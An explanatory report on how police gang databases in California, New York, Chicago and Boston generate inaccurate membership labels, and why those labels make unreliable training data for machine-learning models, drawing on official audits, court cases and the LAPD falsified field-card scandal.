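# How Institutional Incentives Corrupt Labels in High-Stakes Training Data: The Evidence from Gang Databases

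## What gang databases are and how their entries become training labels

A gang database is a police record system that lists people as suspected gang members or associates, usually without a conviction. Each entry gives the person's name, the gang police link them to, and the grounds for the link, such as an admission to an officer, a tattoo, or the company they keep. Training a machine learning model to identify likely gang members requires thousands of past cases already labeled as members or non-members, and a gang database can supply them. Auditors in California, Chicago and New York have found serious faults in how these databases classify people.

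Police say they keep gang databases to solve and prevent violent crime. In the California State Auditor's *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016), agencies say the state's shared database, CalGang, helps them find one another's records of suspected gang members and makes joint investigations easier. New York Police Department (NYPD) officials told the city's inspector general for the police (OIG-NYPD) that knowing who belongs to which group helps them prevent violence between groups, including retaliation (*An Investigation into NYPD's Criminal Group Database*, 2023). Vital City's *Gang Databases Are Crucial to Shooting Reduction Efforts* argues that reducing shootings depends on accurately identifying the people most at risk of shooting or being shot, so the city should reform its database and keep it. Under NYPD's policy, *Criminal Group Database* (2026), an entry is an investigative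 lead and not proof of criminal behaviour.

### Three systems, their size and their status

CalGang is a statewide gang database that California law enforcement agencies join voluntarily. It runs on software from 1997, which federal agencies, other states and Canada have also used under the name GangNet. In November 2015, CalGang listed more than 150,000 people, according to the California State Auditor, and agencies were already removing more people than they added. A 2017 statute then put the California Department of Justice in charge, and the department adopted binding regulations in 2020. The department counted 9,948 records on 30 September 2025, according to its annual report for that year. The number of people may be lower, because two agencies in different regions can each enter the same person.

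The NYPD introduced its Criminal Group Database in 2013, and the public learned of it in 2017 from advocacy groups and journalists. It began with about 34,000 people. The Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD found 16,141 active entries in December 2022. The count had fallen 47 percent, to 8,563, by October 2025, according to the office's follow-up report, New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Reviews NYPD's Response* (2025).

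Chicago's gang entries are harder to count because its police never had a single database. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Review of Chicago Police Department's "Gang Database"* (2019) describes gang information scattered across internal databases, forms and repositories, and more supplied by outside agencies. One source was the Gang Arrest Card, an electronic form that officers completed after arresting anyone they believed belonged to a street gang or organized criminal group.

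CalGang and the New York database were both still in use at the start of 2026, though the New York database's future is less certain. A city council member and the public advocate have proposed a bill to abolish it, and in April 2026 Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who has criticised the database, described its recent reforms as part of an "active discussion" (New York Amsterdam News, *Calls grow for Mamdani to abolish the NYPD gang database*, 2026). Two months later, *Under the Gun Part 2* (Chaffers, 2026) still reported on it as a current enforcement tool. The NYPD has agreed to publish each year how many entries it adds, renews and deactivates (NYPD, 2026).

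In April 2019, Chicago police published a draft order for a replacement system, the Criminal Enterprise Database. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Recent Developments on Chicago Police Department's Use of Gang Data* (November 2023) describes the Gang Arrest Card as the practice in 2019. It is unclear whether Chicago police run a successor in late 2026.

Removing people from CalGang does not remove them from older copies of the data. An analyst who trained a model on a full extract from November 2015 would be using labels for at least 140,000 people who are no longer in the system.

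### The life of an entry

In a hypothetical case under the CalGang rules of 2015, an officer stops a 19-year-old standing outside a house with two men whom police already list as gang members. The officer makes no arrest but records the young man's name, location, clothes, tattoos and companions on a field interview card, a form for documenting a stop or conversation. The police department's interests can influence this record before anyone opens CalGang, because commanders decide which corners officers watch and may treat a large number of completed cards as a sign of hard work.

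Next, a gang officer or an administrative employee compares the card with the inclusion criteria, the grounds for entering a person in the database. CalGang had ten criteria and generally required two to enter someone as a gang member. One was being seen with documented gang members and another was frequenting a gang area, so a person could meet both by spending a few evenings on the same corner. Admitting membership in a jail housing interview was enough by itself. The committee that set these rules consisted of law enforcement staff, so the people who wanted the intelligence also decided how much evidence an entry required.

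Someone then creates a record in CalGang, a pointer system whose records refer to documents held elsewhere, such as the interview card or an arrest report. Officers must base an arrest or a warrant application on those documents rather than on the entry. Law enforcement officials told the California State Auditor that an entry therefore has little effect on anyone's life. The auditor disagreed because it had found at least four appeal court cases in which expert opinions about gang membership drew on a gang database, and three agencies that used CalGang to screen people for jobs or military service.

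State guidelines called for a supervisor to check the paperwork before entry. This check is most useful when the supervisor has no stake in the result, which was not always the case. A Sonoma County sergeant who was responsible for auditing the whole region's CalGang records said that he entered about 95 percent of his own agency's records. In New York, OIG-NYPD sampled 494 entries made under an earlier procedure and found that in about a tenth of them one person had filled more than one approval role. Under the current policy, a nomination goes through the officer's supervisor, a social media analysis unit and that unit's supervisor.

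If police record nothing further about the young man, the system must purge his entry after five years. (California has since cut the period to three years for minors.) Any new contact that meets a criterion restarts the period, so a person whom officers stop often will tend to stay listed longer than an equally involved person whom they seldom meet. Few people left CalGang because an official reconsidered their entry. Of 34,937 removals in 2014, agencies made 199 by hand, and the rest were purges. An agency that deletes a record early loses a possible lead and gains little.

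New York reviews entries every three years for adults and every two for minors instead of letting them expire automatically. In 2023, the detective who activated new entries also decided which old ones to renew. Under the February 2026 policy, reviewers keep a person in the database if they have an unsealed arrest for a violent crime, a weapons offense or a crime on the group's behalf. They also keep anyone who is on probation, on parole or in custody on the review date, although being on probation is weak evidence that someone still belongs to a gang.

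Other officers and agencies can look the young man up. In California, an agency without its own access, including a federal or out-of-state one, can ask a member agency to run a "proxy query" on its behalf. State regulations bar disclosure for decisions about jobs, housing or education and for immigration enforcement, unless another law requires it. In New York, all of the roughly 33,000 uniformed officers can search for a name in the Domain Awareness System, the department's general search tool, and see which gang police have tied that person to. According to OIG-NYPD, only about 10,000 of them can open the forms that give the reasons.

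### How an entry becomes a label

The most common kind of machine-learning model learns from examples, each of which pairs a description of a case with an answer, called the training label. To build a model that estimates whether someone belongs to a gang, an analyst might make a table with one row per person. The columns give age, neighbourhood, police stops and past arrests, and the last column marks each person 1 for a gang member or 0 for a non-member. The training program gives each descriptive column a weight and uses the weights to compute a score for every row. It then repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the scores closer to the labels, without checking whether the labels are correct.

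Nobody has a list of all the real gang members in a city, so the analyst fills the column from an administrative record, which an institution creates for its own work rather than for research or training models. If the young man has an active entry on the day of the export, he gets a 1. That 1 is the recorded label, the category written in the record. The true label is whether he actually belongs to a gang, even if nobody knows the answer. The 0s also contain errors, because they include gang members police haven't noticed, along with people police investigated and cleared and people police never met.

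The export also omits who assigned the label, when, under which rule, on what evidence, and whether anyone has reviewed or changed it since. A detective who doubts an entry can read the interview card, but a training program receives only a column of 1s and 0s, so it treats an admission on video the same as a glimpse of a red shirt. Police defend an entry as only a lead, but that defence carries little weight here because no one follows up the lead before the model is trained on it.

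An entry can be unsupported, false or out of date, and these distinctions matter for the rest of this report. If the interview card has gone missing, the young man's entry lacks documentary support, though he may well be a gang member. If the card is on file and accurate, but the two men outside the house were his cousins and he never joined a gang, the entry is supported but false. If he belonged to a gang in 2015 and left in 2017, the entry was once true but is now out of date.

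Label noise is a mismatch between recorded and true labels. Here *Y* is the true label and *R* is the recorded one, with 1 meaning "gang member". The false-label rate, P(*R* = 1 | *Y* = 0), is the share of non-members recorded as members. It is easily confused with the share of entries that are false. In a hypothetical district of 1,000 people, 50 belong to a gang, and police list 40 of them along with 19 non-members. The false-label rate is 19 out of 950, or 2 percent, while 19 of the 59 entries, or 32 percent, are false. A reviewer who samples entries may be able to estimate the 32 percent, but estimating the 2 percent also requires a figure for the people outside the database.

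The errors may not be spread evenly. If all 19 wrongly listed people live in one neighbourhood with 190 non-members, the false-label rate is 10 percent there and zero everywhere else. Statisticians call label noise feature-dependent when the error rate varies with a person's characteristics, such as neighbourhood or number of police stops. There is good reason to expect this in gang databases, because each stop gives police another chance to fill out a card on someone.

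A model can also use a gang entry as an input instead of a label, for example to predict who will be involved in a shooting. The entry contains the same errors in either case.

### The official audits

Most of what outsiders know about the quality of gang labels comes from a few official reviews, which drew on different material. The California State Auditor did a source-document audit, tracing each sampled entry back to the paper, report or video behind it. OIG-NYPD read the forms that New York police fill out to justify their own entries. Chicago's Office of Inspector General reviewed the police department's practices as a whole and analysed the gang data in its arrest reports.

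| Auditor | Year | Material examined | Question asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| California State Auditor | 2016 | Extract of CalGang; source documents for 100 people and 563 criteria entries at four agencies; nine gangs | Do agencies follow the rules that protect people's rights, and can they support what they entered? |
| Chicago Office of Inspector General | 2019 | Policies, training sessions, staff interviews, gang data in arrest reports, outside agencies' access | How do Chicago police collect, store and share gang information? |
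| OIG-NYPD | 2023 | Summary data on 16,141 entries; forms for a random sample of 494 people; forms for 26 children entered at ages 11 to 14 | How do police use the database, and what are its value, harms, risks and costs? |
| Chicago Office of Inspector General | 2023 | The department's response to the 2019 review and its plans for a new system | What has changed since 2019? |
| New York City Department of Investigation | 2025 | Entries and forms for 531 people; revised police policies | Have police carried out eight of the recommendations they accepted in 2023? |
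| California Department of Justice | 2025 (yearly) | CalGang records and gang listings, with source documents from the agencies | Do the records and the gangs meet the state's minimum requirements? |

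## How inclusion criteria produce wrong labels

Inclusion criteria are a proxy for gang membership, which officers cannot observe directly. Errors can arise when someone records a criterion that the evidence does not support, or when a person meets a criterion because of where he lives or who his friends are but has never joined a gang. Auditors can measure the first kind of error by comparing entries with files. The second kind would occur even if a department followed its own rules perfectly, and the audits did not measure how often it happens.

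### The rules in California and New York

To be entered in CalGang, a person had to meet any two of ten criteria, except that an admission in a custody interview was enough on its own. One criterion was an arrest for an offence "consistent with usual gang activity", but the California State Auditor noted in *Audit Results*, the findings chapter of its 2016 review, that the committee behind the criteria had not said which offences these were.

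CalGang also had a rule for adding gangs. A gang needed at least three people, a common name, sign or symbol, and a pattern of criminal gang activity. The auditors examined nine gangs, and agencies had proof for only one, in Los Angeles, that it met this rule when they added it. The other eight met it by the time of the audit. The Sonoma County sergeant who added gangs for 30 counties worked from summaries that other agencies sent him, then destroyed the summaries. Once a gang was in the system, any agency in the region could start linking people to it.

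New York had two routes into its database when OIG-NYPD investigated it. Option A required one of two things. Either the person admitted membership, to an officer or through a post on their own social media account, or police had a reasonable belief that the person was a member and two independent sources said so. Option B required any two of the following:

- frequent presence at a known group location
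- possession of group documents
- association with known members
- posts that show the person with known members and with group paraphernalia
- scars or tattoos linked to a group
- frequent use of a group's colours and hand signs

In December 2022, 7,104 of the 16,141 active entries were based on Option A alone, another 7,104 on both options, and 1,933 on Option B alone. The most common ground by far was self-admission, which police had cited 10,326 times.

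The 10,326 figure combines people who told an officer they were in a gang with people counted as admitting it on social media, because the form did not require officers to state which kind of admission they meant. OIG-NYPD found that when people told an officer, the forms generally gave the officers' names, the date and what the person said. Admissions by social media were much weaker. The policy required a post in which membership was "clearly articulated", but officers had accepted certain emojis alone, or photographs of the person with known gang members. Some forms cited a person's entire Facebook or Instagram account and no particular post.

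An officer could add someone to the database under Option A by treating a photograph of them with gang members as an admission, which needed no other evidence. This undercut Option B, which required a second criterion in addition to association with gang members.

Under Option B, the same fact could count as both of the required grounds. A photograph of someone flashing a hand sign, posted online, could satisfy both the hand-sign and social media criteria. On one form, the two grounds were "social media" and "other", and the explanation given for "other" was social media. Officers also recorded people's home addresses, entire public housing developments and large precincts as gang locations. Police entered two minors in the database partly because they frequented the housing developments where they lived.

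The NYPD has since tightened these rules. An October 2023 addendum revised the criteria, and the February 2026 policy no longer contains Option B. It keeps the two grounds of Option A, and the nominating officer cannot be one of the two sources. Each nomination now needs a written narrative and supporting documents. But the NYPD still accepts self-admission through a person's own social media account, and the entry rule doesn't specify what a post must show. Reviewers also don't reapply the entry criteria to old entries, so someone police added under Option B can stay in the database because he is on probation when his review comes up.

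### How often the files backed the criteria

In California, the auditors selected the CalGang records of 25 people from each of four agencies and looked for evidence supporting each criterion recorded against them. Of the 563 criteria entries, 131 (23 percent) lacked support. For 13 of the 100 people, too few supported criteria remained to justify including them in CalGang.

The second figure is lower because a person with many recorded criteria can have several that are unsupported and still have two that are supported. Los Angeles and Sonoma each had 48 unsupported criteria. The people sampled in Los Angeles averaged between eight and nine criteria, and only two of the 25 lacked adequate support, compared with seven in Sonoma, where the average was about five. The auditors sampled 25 people from each agency regardless of its size, so the 13 percent describes only their sample, not CalGang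 as a whole.

| Criterion | Unsupported | Reviewed | Share unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted being a gang member | 31 | 136 | 23% |
| Arrested for an offence consistent with gang activity | 29 | 70 | 41% |
| Seen associating with documented gang members | 28 | 98 | 29% |
| Known to have gang tattoos | 16 | 104 | 15% |
| Identified by a reliable informant or source | 8 | 11 | 73% |
| Seen wearing gang dress | 7 | 33 | 21% |
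| Seen frequenting gang areas | 6 | 63 | 10% |
| Seen displaying gang symbols or hand signs | 3 | 12 | 25% |
| Admitted membership in a custody housing interview | 3 | 35 | 9% |
| Identified by an untested informant | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| All criteria | 131 | 563 | 23% |

Some of the failure rates are low partly because the auditors applied a lenient test. They accepted an officer's written statement that a tattoo, a piece of clothing or a street was gang-related. For gang areas, they also accepted the judgement of the database's administrators, even when the officer in the field had recorded nothing about the location.

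The files for the 34 failed admission entries (31 ordinary ones and three from custody interviews) either contained no admission or recorded a denial, even though admission should be the most reliable criterion because the person supplies the answer. Sonoma had listed one man partly because he supposedly admitted membership in a county jail interview. According to the written record of that interview, he said he was not currently a member and asked not to be housed with the gang that CalGang later linked him to. The only criterion that held up was association with gang members, which was based on an officer seeing him in the garage of a house that a documented gang member had left.

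The recorded admission was false, because the man had said the opposite. His denial doesn't prove that he wasn't in the gang, since a member may have reasons to lie to a jail officer, but it would be odd for a current member to ask to be kept away from the gang. The true label remains unknown.

The California State Auditor named two main causes of these errors. Administrative staff or designated officers often entered criteria that someone else had observed, and no independent party regularly checked the entries. Both can produce wrong labels without anyone deliberately falsifying a record.

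Supervisor review does not seem to have helped much. Los Angeles was the only one of the four agencies where a supervisor generally reviewed records before entry, and 23 percent of its criteria lacked support. In Santa Ana and the Santa Clara sample, where one officer or analyst could decide alone, the rates were 14 and 16 percent. The samples are small and the agencies differ in other ways, but the comparison offers no evidence that review fixes a loose criterion.

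New York's forms had similar gaps. Among 136 sampled entries that relied at least partly on two independent sources, OIG-NYPD found ten that named no source and 27 that named only one. Fewer than a third of the forms that cited known associates gave enough detail to show the association existed. Officers rarely cited colours or hand signs, but usually documented them adequately when they did.

### Criteria that assume their own conclusion

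Requiring two criteria instead of one makes sense if the second is separate evidence. Suppose that 5 percent of the people in a district of 1,000 belong to gangs, and that a criterion fits 40 percent of members and 10 percent of non-members. Then 20 members and 95 non-members meet it, so 17 percent of those who meet it are members. If a second criterion has the same rates and is independent of the first, 8 members and 9 or 10 non-members meet both, and the share of members rises to 46 percent. If the second criterion follows from the first, the share stays at 17 percent, even though the form now lists two grounds.

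Of the 29 arrest entries that failed the audit statewide, nine involved people for whom the auditors could find no arrest for any offence. The other 20 involved common offences, such as drug possession or violating probation, with no necessary link to gangs. When the auditors questioned an arrest for illegally possessing ammunition, the Sonoma administrator answered that "possession of ammunition by a gang member is a gang crime". Even if that is true, the arrest was supposed to help establish that the man was a gang member, and the administrator's answer assumed he already was. With this reasoning, an officer could count any offence by a presumed member as evidence of membership.

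The committee had given no definition, so the auditors used the list of offences in California's Penal Code that can establish a group as a criminal street gang. Sonoma also objected, with more reason, that a crime outside the list can still benefit a gang and that a crime on it may have nothing to do with one. Both points are right, but they mean that an agency needs evidence about the particular crime. The California State Auditor replied that Sonoma had not tried to show that the offences it used supported a gang. When asked about similar entries, Santa Ana agreed to remove one for loitering and two for drug possession.

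The second circular criterion was identification by "a reliable informant/source". Los Angeles police had used it for a person whose file mentioned no informant. Their administrator explained that the "reliable source would be the officer making the determination". On that reading, an officer's belief that someone is a gang member is enough to meet one criterion. Someone reading the form can't tell that the reliable source is the same officer who made the determination.

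New York's ban on counting the nominating officer closes the simplest form of this loop but leaves a longer one open. Every uniformed officer can look up a listed person's gang, so two officers could each vouch for a membership that both learned of from an earlier entry. The entry rule doesn't explain what "independent" means, so whether the two officers would qualify depends on how the department reads the word.

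### How one wrong label leads to others

Association differs from the other criteria because whether someone meets it depends on another person's label. Standing next to a friend becomes evidence of gang membership once police list the friend, whereas a tattoo is the same however the wearer's friends are labeled.

Boston police assign points for different kinds of evidence and add a person to their gang database when the total reaches a threshold. *Unmasking the Boston Police Department's Gang Database*, a 2024 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, gives the point values under the current rule, which dates from June 2021 and sets the threshold at ten.

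| Points | Grounds |
|---|---|
| 9 | Court and investigative documents; membership documents; earlier validation by a law enforcement agency |
| 8 | Self-admission; known group tattoo or marking; being named in documents as a member or associate; taking part in gang publications |
| 8, or 3 if in custody | Possession of documents; being the victim or target of a rival group |
| 5 | Reliable confidential informant; information from investigation or surveillance |
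| 4 | Association documented in a police incident report, each time; group clothing or other identifiers |
| 2 | Contact with a known gang associate in a field report, each time; group photograph; possession of gang publications |
| 1 | Anonymous tip; published news account |

Under the previous rule, from 2017, six points made someone a gang associate and ten made them a member. The best-documented case from that period is *Diaz Ortiz v. Garland* (2022), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. Cristian Diaz Ortiz had come from El Salvador at 16 and was living with relatives in East Boston. In August 2018, immigration agents arrested him as a suspected member of MS-13, a violent gang that operates in the United States and Central America. He had 21 points but no earlier arrests.

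All 21 of Diaz Ortiz's points came from nine encounters in which police connected him with supposed gang members or associates. In the first, he was smoking marijuana in an alley with another teenager, whom the report did not describe as a gang member. In another, two school police officers chatted with a student in a full face mask, whom they identified as an MS-13 member, and watched him walk over to a group of boys that included Diaz Ortiz. Diaz Ortiz received five points for that encounter, but two for similar ones.

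On 3 April 2018, an officer found Diaz Ortiz and a friend skipping school and smoking marijuana in a park. The officer's report described both as verified MS-13 members, although Diaz Ortiz then had nine points, one short of the threshold for membership. He passed the threshold only when that report was used to give him two more points for the encounter.

The First Circuit found nothing in the record to explain how police had chosen the point values or why ten points should indicate membership. It also noted that several reports called his companions gang members because the database listed them as members, presumably under the same point system. The court concluded that an identification based on points alone is unreliable, but it did not decide whether he belonged to MS-13.

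Under the 2017 rule, a mistaken label could spread from one person to another and then become more serious for both. In a hypothetical case, one of two friends has six points, which makes him an associate. The law review note describes a real young man who reached six points this way, with four for a brand of hat and two for being seen with verified members. The other friend has no points. Officers see the two together three times and give the second friend two points each time, so he becomes an associate too. Each friend now gets points for being seen with the other. After two more sightings both have ten points, and the database lists them as gang members, although the only new evidence is that officers saw them together five times.

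In 2021 Boston stopped accepting field reports as the only basis for an entry, and required an analyst and a supervisor to check each submission. But a person can still be entered for association alone, because three contacts in field reports give six points and one association in a police incident report gives the other four needed.

Other grounds are nearly as easy for a non-member to meet. A tattoo and a piece of clothing add up to 12 points. Being the victim of an attack that police attribute to a rival group can add eight. The note describes a teenager whom police listed mainly because someone assaulted him at school. His family had left El Salvador to escape gang violence.

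These cases became public through lawyers and journalists, so they don't show much about how common such entries are, and in at least one the label may well have been correct. The man's tattoo of El Salvador's telephone code and a blue and white bandana were enough to reach the threshold, while his arrest with a knife in the company of alleged members counted for less. An immigration judge found the basis for his listing so weak that the man was released, shortly before a suspected gang-related crime to which he was later connected. The rule gave the most weight to the worst evidence, which made a possibly correct label hard to believe.

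California and New York did not use a point system, but one wrong entry could lead to another there too. A police representative told OIG-NYPD that writing "Happy Birthday" on a gang member's Facebook page could make someone a known associate. The inspector general warned that people listed this way could then be used as the association that justified listing someone else. In California, an association entry could pass the audit if the files documented that the person's companions were gang members. A wrongly listed companion would presumably have met that test. None of the audits traced how many entries stem from a mistaken one, so the size of the effect is unknown.

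### What repeated stops do

A criterion will produce wrong entries if officers have enough chances to record it, even if they apply it honestly and it doesn't depend on anyone else's label. Suppose that each time officers stop a certain non-member, there is a 10 percent chance that they record one criterion against him, such as wearing a colour or standing on a corner associated with a gang. Suppose also that the stops are independent and that any two recorded criteria are enough for an entry.

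If *p* is the chance per stop and *n* the number of stops, the chance of reaching two is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1).

The first subtraction removes the cases in which officers never record a criterion, and the second removes those in which they record exactly one. For comparison, the table also includes a gang member, assuming a 40 percent chance that officers record a criterion at each stop.

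| Stops | Non-member listed (10% per stop) | Member listed (40% per stop) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 8.1% | 66.3% |
| 10 | 26.4% | 95.4% |
| 20 | 60.8% | 99.9% |

Between three stops and ten, a non-member's risk of being listed rises more than ninefold, although his behaviour has not changed. If two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 non-members, and police stop everyone three times in one and ten times in the other, they will list about 28 non-members in the first and 264 in the second. By the thirteenth stop, a non-member's chance of being listed is 37.9 percent, higher than that of a gang member whom police have stopped three times. The label then partly measures how often police stop someone, which is feature-dependent label noise with police attention as the feature.

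The rule is flawed because it counts the criteria officers observe but ignores stops where they see nothing suspicious. Officers don't fill in a form to report that they saw no signs of gang membership. As a result, someone who meets two criteria over twenty stops gets the same entry as someone who meets two over two stops.

Police could reasonably answer that they stop people they suspect, not people at random, so a long record of stops may itself be a sign of involvement. To the extent that this is true, the example overstates the problem. But officers also stop people because commanders have sent them to a particular corner, and the entry does not show which reason applied. The example also understates the problem in one respect, since a person could meet both criteria in a single evening on the wrong corner with the wrong friends.

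### The agencies' replies

Los Angeles police defended their officers' judgement. Gang officers there take a week-long course in gang awareness and a shorter one on CalGang, pass a background review and keep training afterwards. Officers with that experience may well notice things that no list of criteria captures. The auditors did not dispute this, and they accepted what officers wrote about tattoos, clothing and hand signs. They failed entries whose files contained no such observation. An officer's expertise cannot support an entry if the officer never made the observation it cites.

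Sonoma said that the local officer's supervisor generally reviewed the information before it reached CalGang, and that the regional administrator then checked it against the criteria. The auditors answered that a supervisor who approves an arrest report has not checked what someone later types into the database. The administrator himself usually entered Sonoma's own records, and nobody reviewed his entries.

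Sonoma also pointed out, correctly, that a missing document does not make an entry inaccurate. But documents were missing for only about half of the office's 48 unsupported criteria. For the rest, the auditors found the document, and it did not support the entry.

Agencies sometimes conceded that a criterion was wrong but said they could have used another observation from the same file. This is the strongest of the replies for an analyst who needs only a binary label, because a person may be a gang member even if the reason on the form is wrong. It doesn't help anyone who needs to know how strong the evidence was, because the database contains only the recorded reason. Agency representatives often agreed that the entries were inaccurate, and in some cases purged them.

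The defence of CalGang as a mere pointer to other documents holds only if those documents match the entries and people read them before acting. The auditors found no match for almost a quarter of the criteria, and in one court case a CalGang printout itself had apparently gone to the jury.

Diaz Ortiz's case is a harder test because the immigration judge did have the documents behind the label. He had the field reports, which described teenagers on benches and in parks, and a critique by a former Boston police lieutenant who thought Diaz Ortiz should never have been in the database. The judge still cited the "plethora of evidence" that Diaz Ortiz belonged to MS-13, disbelieved his claim to be an evangelical Christian, and refused him asylum. The appeals court overturned that decision by five votes to two, as Newsweek reported, and sent the case back for a new hearing. By then, according to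 his lawyers' brief, Diaz Ortiz had been back in El Salvador for two and a half years.

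## How activity targets produce wrong labels

Activity targets can give officers a reason to list the wrong person, which loose criteria already make easy. If supervisors reward officers who report many gang contacts, an officer who is unsure about someone does better by writing down a gang than by leaving the box blank. Most of the evidence comes from Los Angeles, where prosecutors charged six police officers in 2020 with falsifying field interview cards.

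### Quotas, counts and informal pressure

A formal quota sets a number that officers must reach to avoid a penalty. With a tracked count, supervisors record each officer's total and can use it to judge their performance, but they don't set a required number. Informal pressure covers the other ways officers learn what their superiors want, such as praise for a gun seizure or a remark about a slow week.

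Officers and their departments often disagree about whether a target is a goal or a quota. Motorcycle officers in the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) alleged in a lawsuit that they had to write at least 18 traffic tickets a shift, and the city settled for $5.9 million, LAist reported. In *Chief Charlie Beck's Response to Settlement of West Traffic Officers' Lawsuits*, the LAPD maintained that it had set goals for how officers used their time and that these were not quotas under the law. A jury in an earlier case had decided otherwise and awarded $2 million. California forbids quotas for arrests and citations, according to the law firm Rains Lucia Stern St. Phalle & Silver. A field interview card is not an arrest or a citation, so the ban may not cover a quota for gang cards.

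The firmest evidence about gang cards is that LAPD kept count of them. For *LAPD's data-driven culture under scrutiny amid scandal over fake gang identifications*, the Los Angeles Times obtained a recap sheet from LAPD's Metropolitan Division that measured officers daily in 16 categories, including guns, citations, arrests and field interviews of gang members. LAPD did not dispute this. In the newspaper's *Division scrutinized for allegedly falsifying interview cards issued the most in LAPD*, Assistant Chief Horace Frank said that the department needed some way to measure performance and that patrol divisions counted cards too. Officials denied that there were quotas.

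Officer Bradley Nielson testified in court that supervisors in the division counted each officer's cards, cared most about the ones on gang members, and gave out benefits accordingly. Nielson had a grievance, since he believed his supervisors had retaliated against him for producing too few cards. But other officers also testified that their card output affected how superiors judged them.

The only evidence of a quota is an allegation by Officer Samantha Fiedler, who sued the city. In the lawsuit, she said "minimums had to be met" for arrests and cards, NBC Los Angeles reported. According to her complaint, commanders demanded more from anyone who went more than a day or two without a gang or gun arrest. In a sworn declaration quoted by MyNewsLA, she called the quota system unofficial, and no written version appears to have surfaced. Fiedler had herself been under investigation over gang cards,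 which gave her a reason to blame her commanders. Prosecutors decided not to charge her.

### The Metropolitan Division case

In 2015, the LAPD doubled the size of its elite, citywide Metropolitan Division to combat a surge in violent crime and sent the new squads to crime hot spots. An anonymous source told the Los Angeles Times that some gang officers from South Los Angeles ended up in the San Fernando Valley, where they did not know the gangs and could not produce the same results. The source said superiors still praised officers who brought in gang members or guns, and no one was interested in a field interview card on an ordinary shopkeeper.

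The Los Angeles Times calculated that Metro had about 4 percent of the department's officers but wrote more than 20 percent of its field interview cards. Metro completed 44,000 cards in the 18 months from July 2018, roughly six times as many per officer as the rest of the force. Its officers filled out cards in 65 percent of their stops, compared with 28 percent for officers who specialised in gang enforcement.

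LAPD said these figures reflected Metro's mission, which was to look for crime instead of answering radio calls. Frank added that gang enforcement officers are often in court. That would explain why they made fewer stops, but not why they filled out cards in a smaller share of the stops they did make. LAPD refused to disclose which cards named a gang, so the figures show how many people Metro documented but not how many it labeled as gang members.

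In early 2019, a mother in Van Nuys received a letter saying that police had identified her son as a gang member. She reported the mistake at a nearby station, where a supervisor compared the officer's paperwork with body-camera video and found inaccuracies. The LAPD removed the gang references to her son and began investigating three officers. Investigators then compared other paperwork with video and looked at the officers' colleagues. By early 2020, they were investigating 20 officers.

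That July, prosecutors charged Braxton Shaw, Michael Coblentz and Nicolas Martinez in a 59-count complaint. The Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office said in *Three LAPD Officers Charged With Conspiracy, Falsifying Information* (2020) that the officers had recorded people as admitting gang membership when video showed they had denied it or had never been asked. Some of the counts against Shaw alleged that he submitted cards with made-up names to look more productive, according to NBC Los Angeles' *LAPD Metropolitan Division officer to stand trial in falsified gang data case* (2023). In October 2020, prosecutors charged three more Metro officers, Rene Braga, Julio Garcia and Raul Uribe, over one card each. By then LAPD had stopped using CalGang, and the state had barred other agencies from using LAPD's entries.

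### Three cards and what the video showed

Justice Gregory Weingart described the three later cases in detail in a 2023 opinion for a state appeals court. Braga and Nielson stopped a car without licence plates in Watts in July 2018. A passenger told Nielson that his blue bandana was not gang clothing and that he wore it to cover staples in his head from a fall at work. Braga wrote on the card that the man had admitted being a gang member, was travelling with another member and was in a gang area. Braga testified that wearing a blue bandana in that spot amounted to an admission. After the stop, the passenger and the supposed other member received letters saying they were in CalGang.

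Garcia stopped a man for jaywalking in March 2018 and did not ask him about gangs, but wrote "S/A", for self-admitted, and named the Eastside Wilmas as the man's gang. A detective who had stopped the man several times thought he was an associate of the rival Westside Wilmas.

Uribe stopped a driver for tinted windows and asked whether he belonged to a gang. The driver said more than once that he did not, but Uribe wrote that he had admitted membership. The man was then added to CalGang for the first time. Uribe testified that he had recognised the driver from a vigil earlier that day for the murdered rapper Nipsey Hussle, but Hussle was not killed until nine months after the stop.

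Weingart found no evidence that any of the three men had admitted gang membership, even on a broad reading of "admitted". He added that the officers might still have been right that they were gang members. If the detective was right about the man stopped for jaywalking, Garcia's card was roughly correct that the man belonged to a gang but named the wrong one.

### What the courts decided

Judge Michael Pastor dismissed the charges against Braga, Garcia and Uribe in February 2022. LAPD had no written definition of "admitted", and officers gave the judge many different interpretations of it. He concluded that the three had not meant to deceive anyone and that any fault lay "higher up in the command structure", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cases against LAPD officers accused of making false gang claims fall apart* (2022). Prosecutors then decided not to charge six other officers, writing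 that Metro supervisors had "taught and condoned" the practice of identifying gang members from information on neither the card nor the video. Prosecutors had now declined to charge 25 officers. Nineteen of them had been present when colleagues allegedly gave false information, but prosecutors concluded they had not known about it.

In May 2022, Pastor also found the three officers factually innocent, which California law allows only when there is no reasonable cause to believe they committed the offence. The appeals court reversed that finding in October 2023. Weingart agreed that a person can admit something without words, for example by pointing to a tattoo. But all the other Metro officers present at the stops said they would not have written "admitted" unless the person had acknowledged gang ties in some way. The court did not decide whether the three had lied and left the dismissals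 in place.

| Officer | Cards in the charges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Braxton Shaw | 43 | Pleaded no contest to six felony counts of filing a false report, July 2024 |
| Michael Coblentz | 7 | Charges dismissed, April 2022 |
| Nicolas Martinez | 2 | Charges dismissed, April 2022 |
| Rene Braga, Julio Garcia, Raul Uribe | 1 each | Charges dismissed, February 2022; finding of factual innocence reversed, October 2023 |

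A judge sentenced Shaw to two years' probation and 250 hours of community service and refused to reduce the felonies to misdemeanors, MyNewsLA reported. Shaw also gave up his certification as a police officer. He had pleaded no contest to six counts, so he was convicted without admitting guilt, and no trial tested the other allegations.

An analyst cannot use the 55 cards in these charges to estimate how many of Metro's 44,000 cards were false. The 55 are not a random sample, because investigators began with one complaint and then looked into the officers' colleagues. Investigators also had to show that an officer broke the law, which is much harder than showing that a label is wrong.

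### The department's denial

LAPD leaders rejected the idea that pressure explained the false cards. "There are no demands placed on an individual within this organization" that would justify lying, Chief Michel Moore said in LAist's *LAPD Chief Moore Says Cops Who Falsify Documents Have 'Absolutely Zero Worth'*. Frank told the Los Angeles Times that tracking gang interviews was no excuse for inventing them. Both men were talking about blame, but counting interviews can make false cards more common without excusing anyone who writes them. Moore also said that the department was examining whether its culture had played a part.

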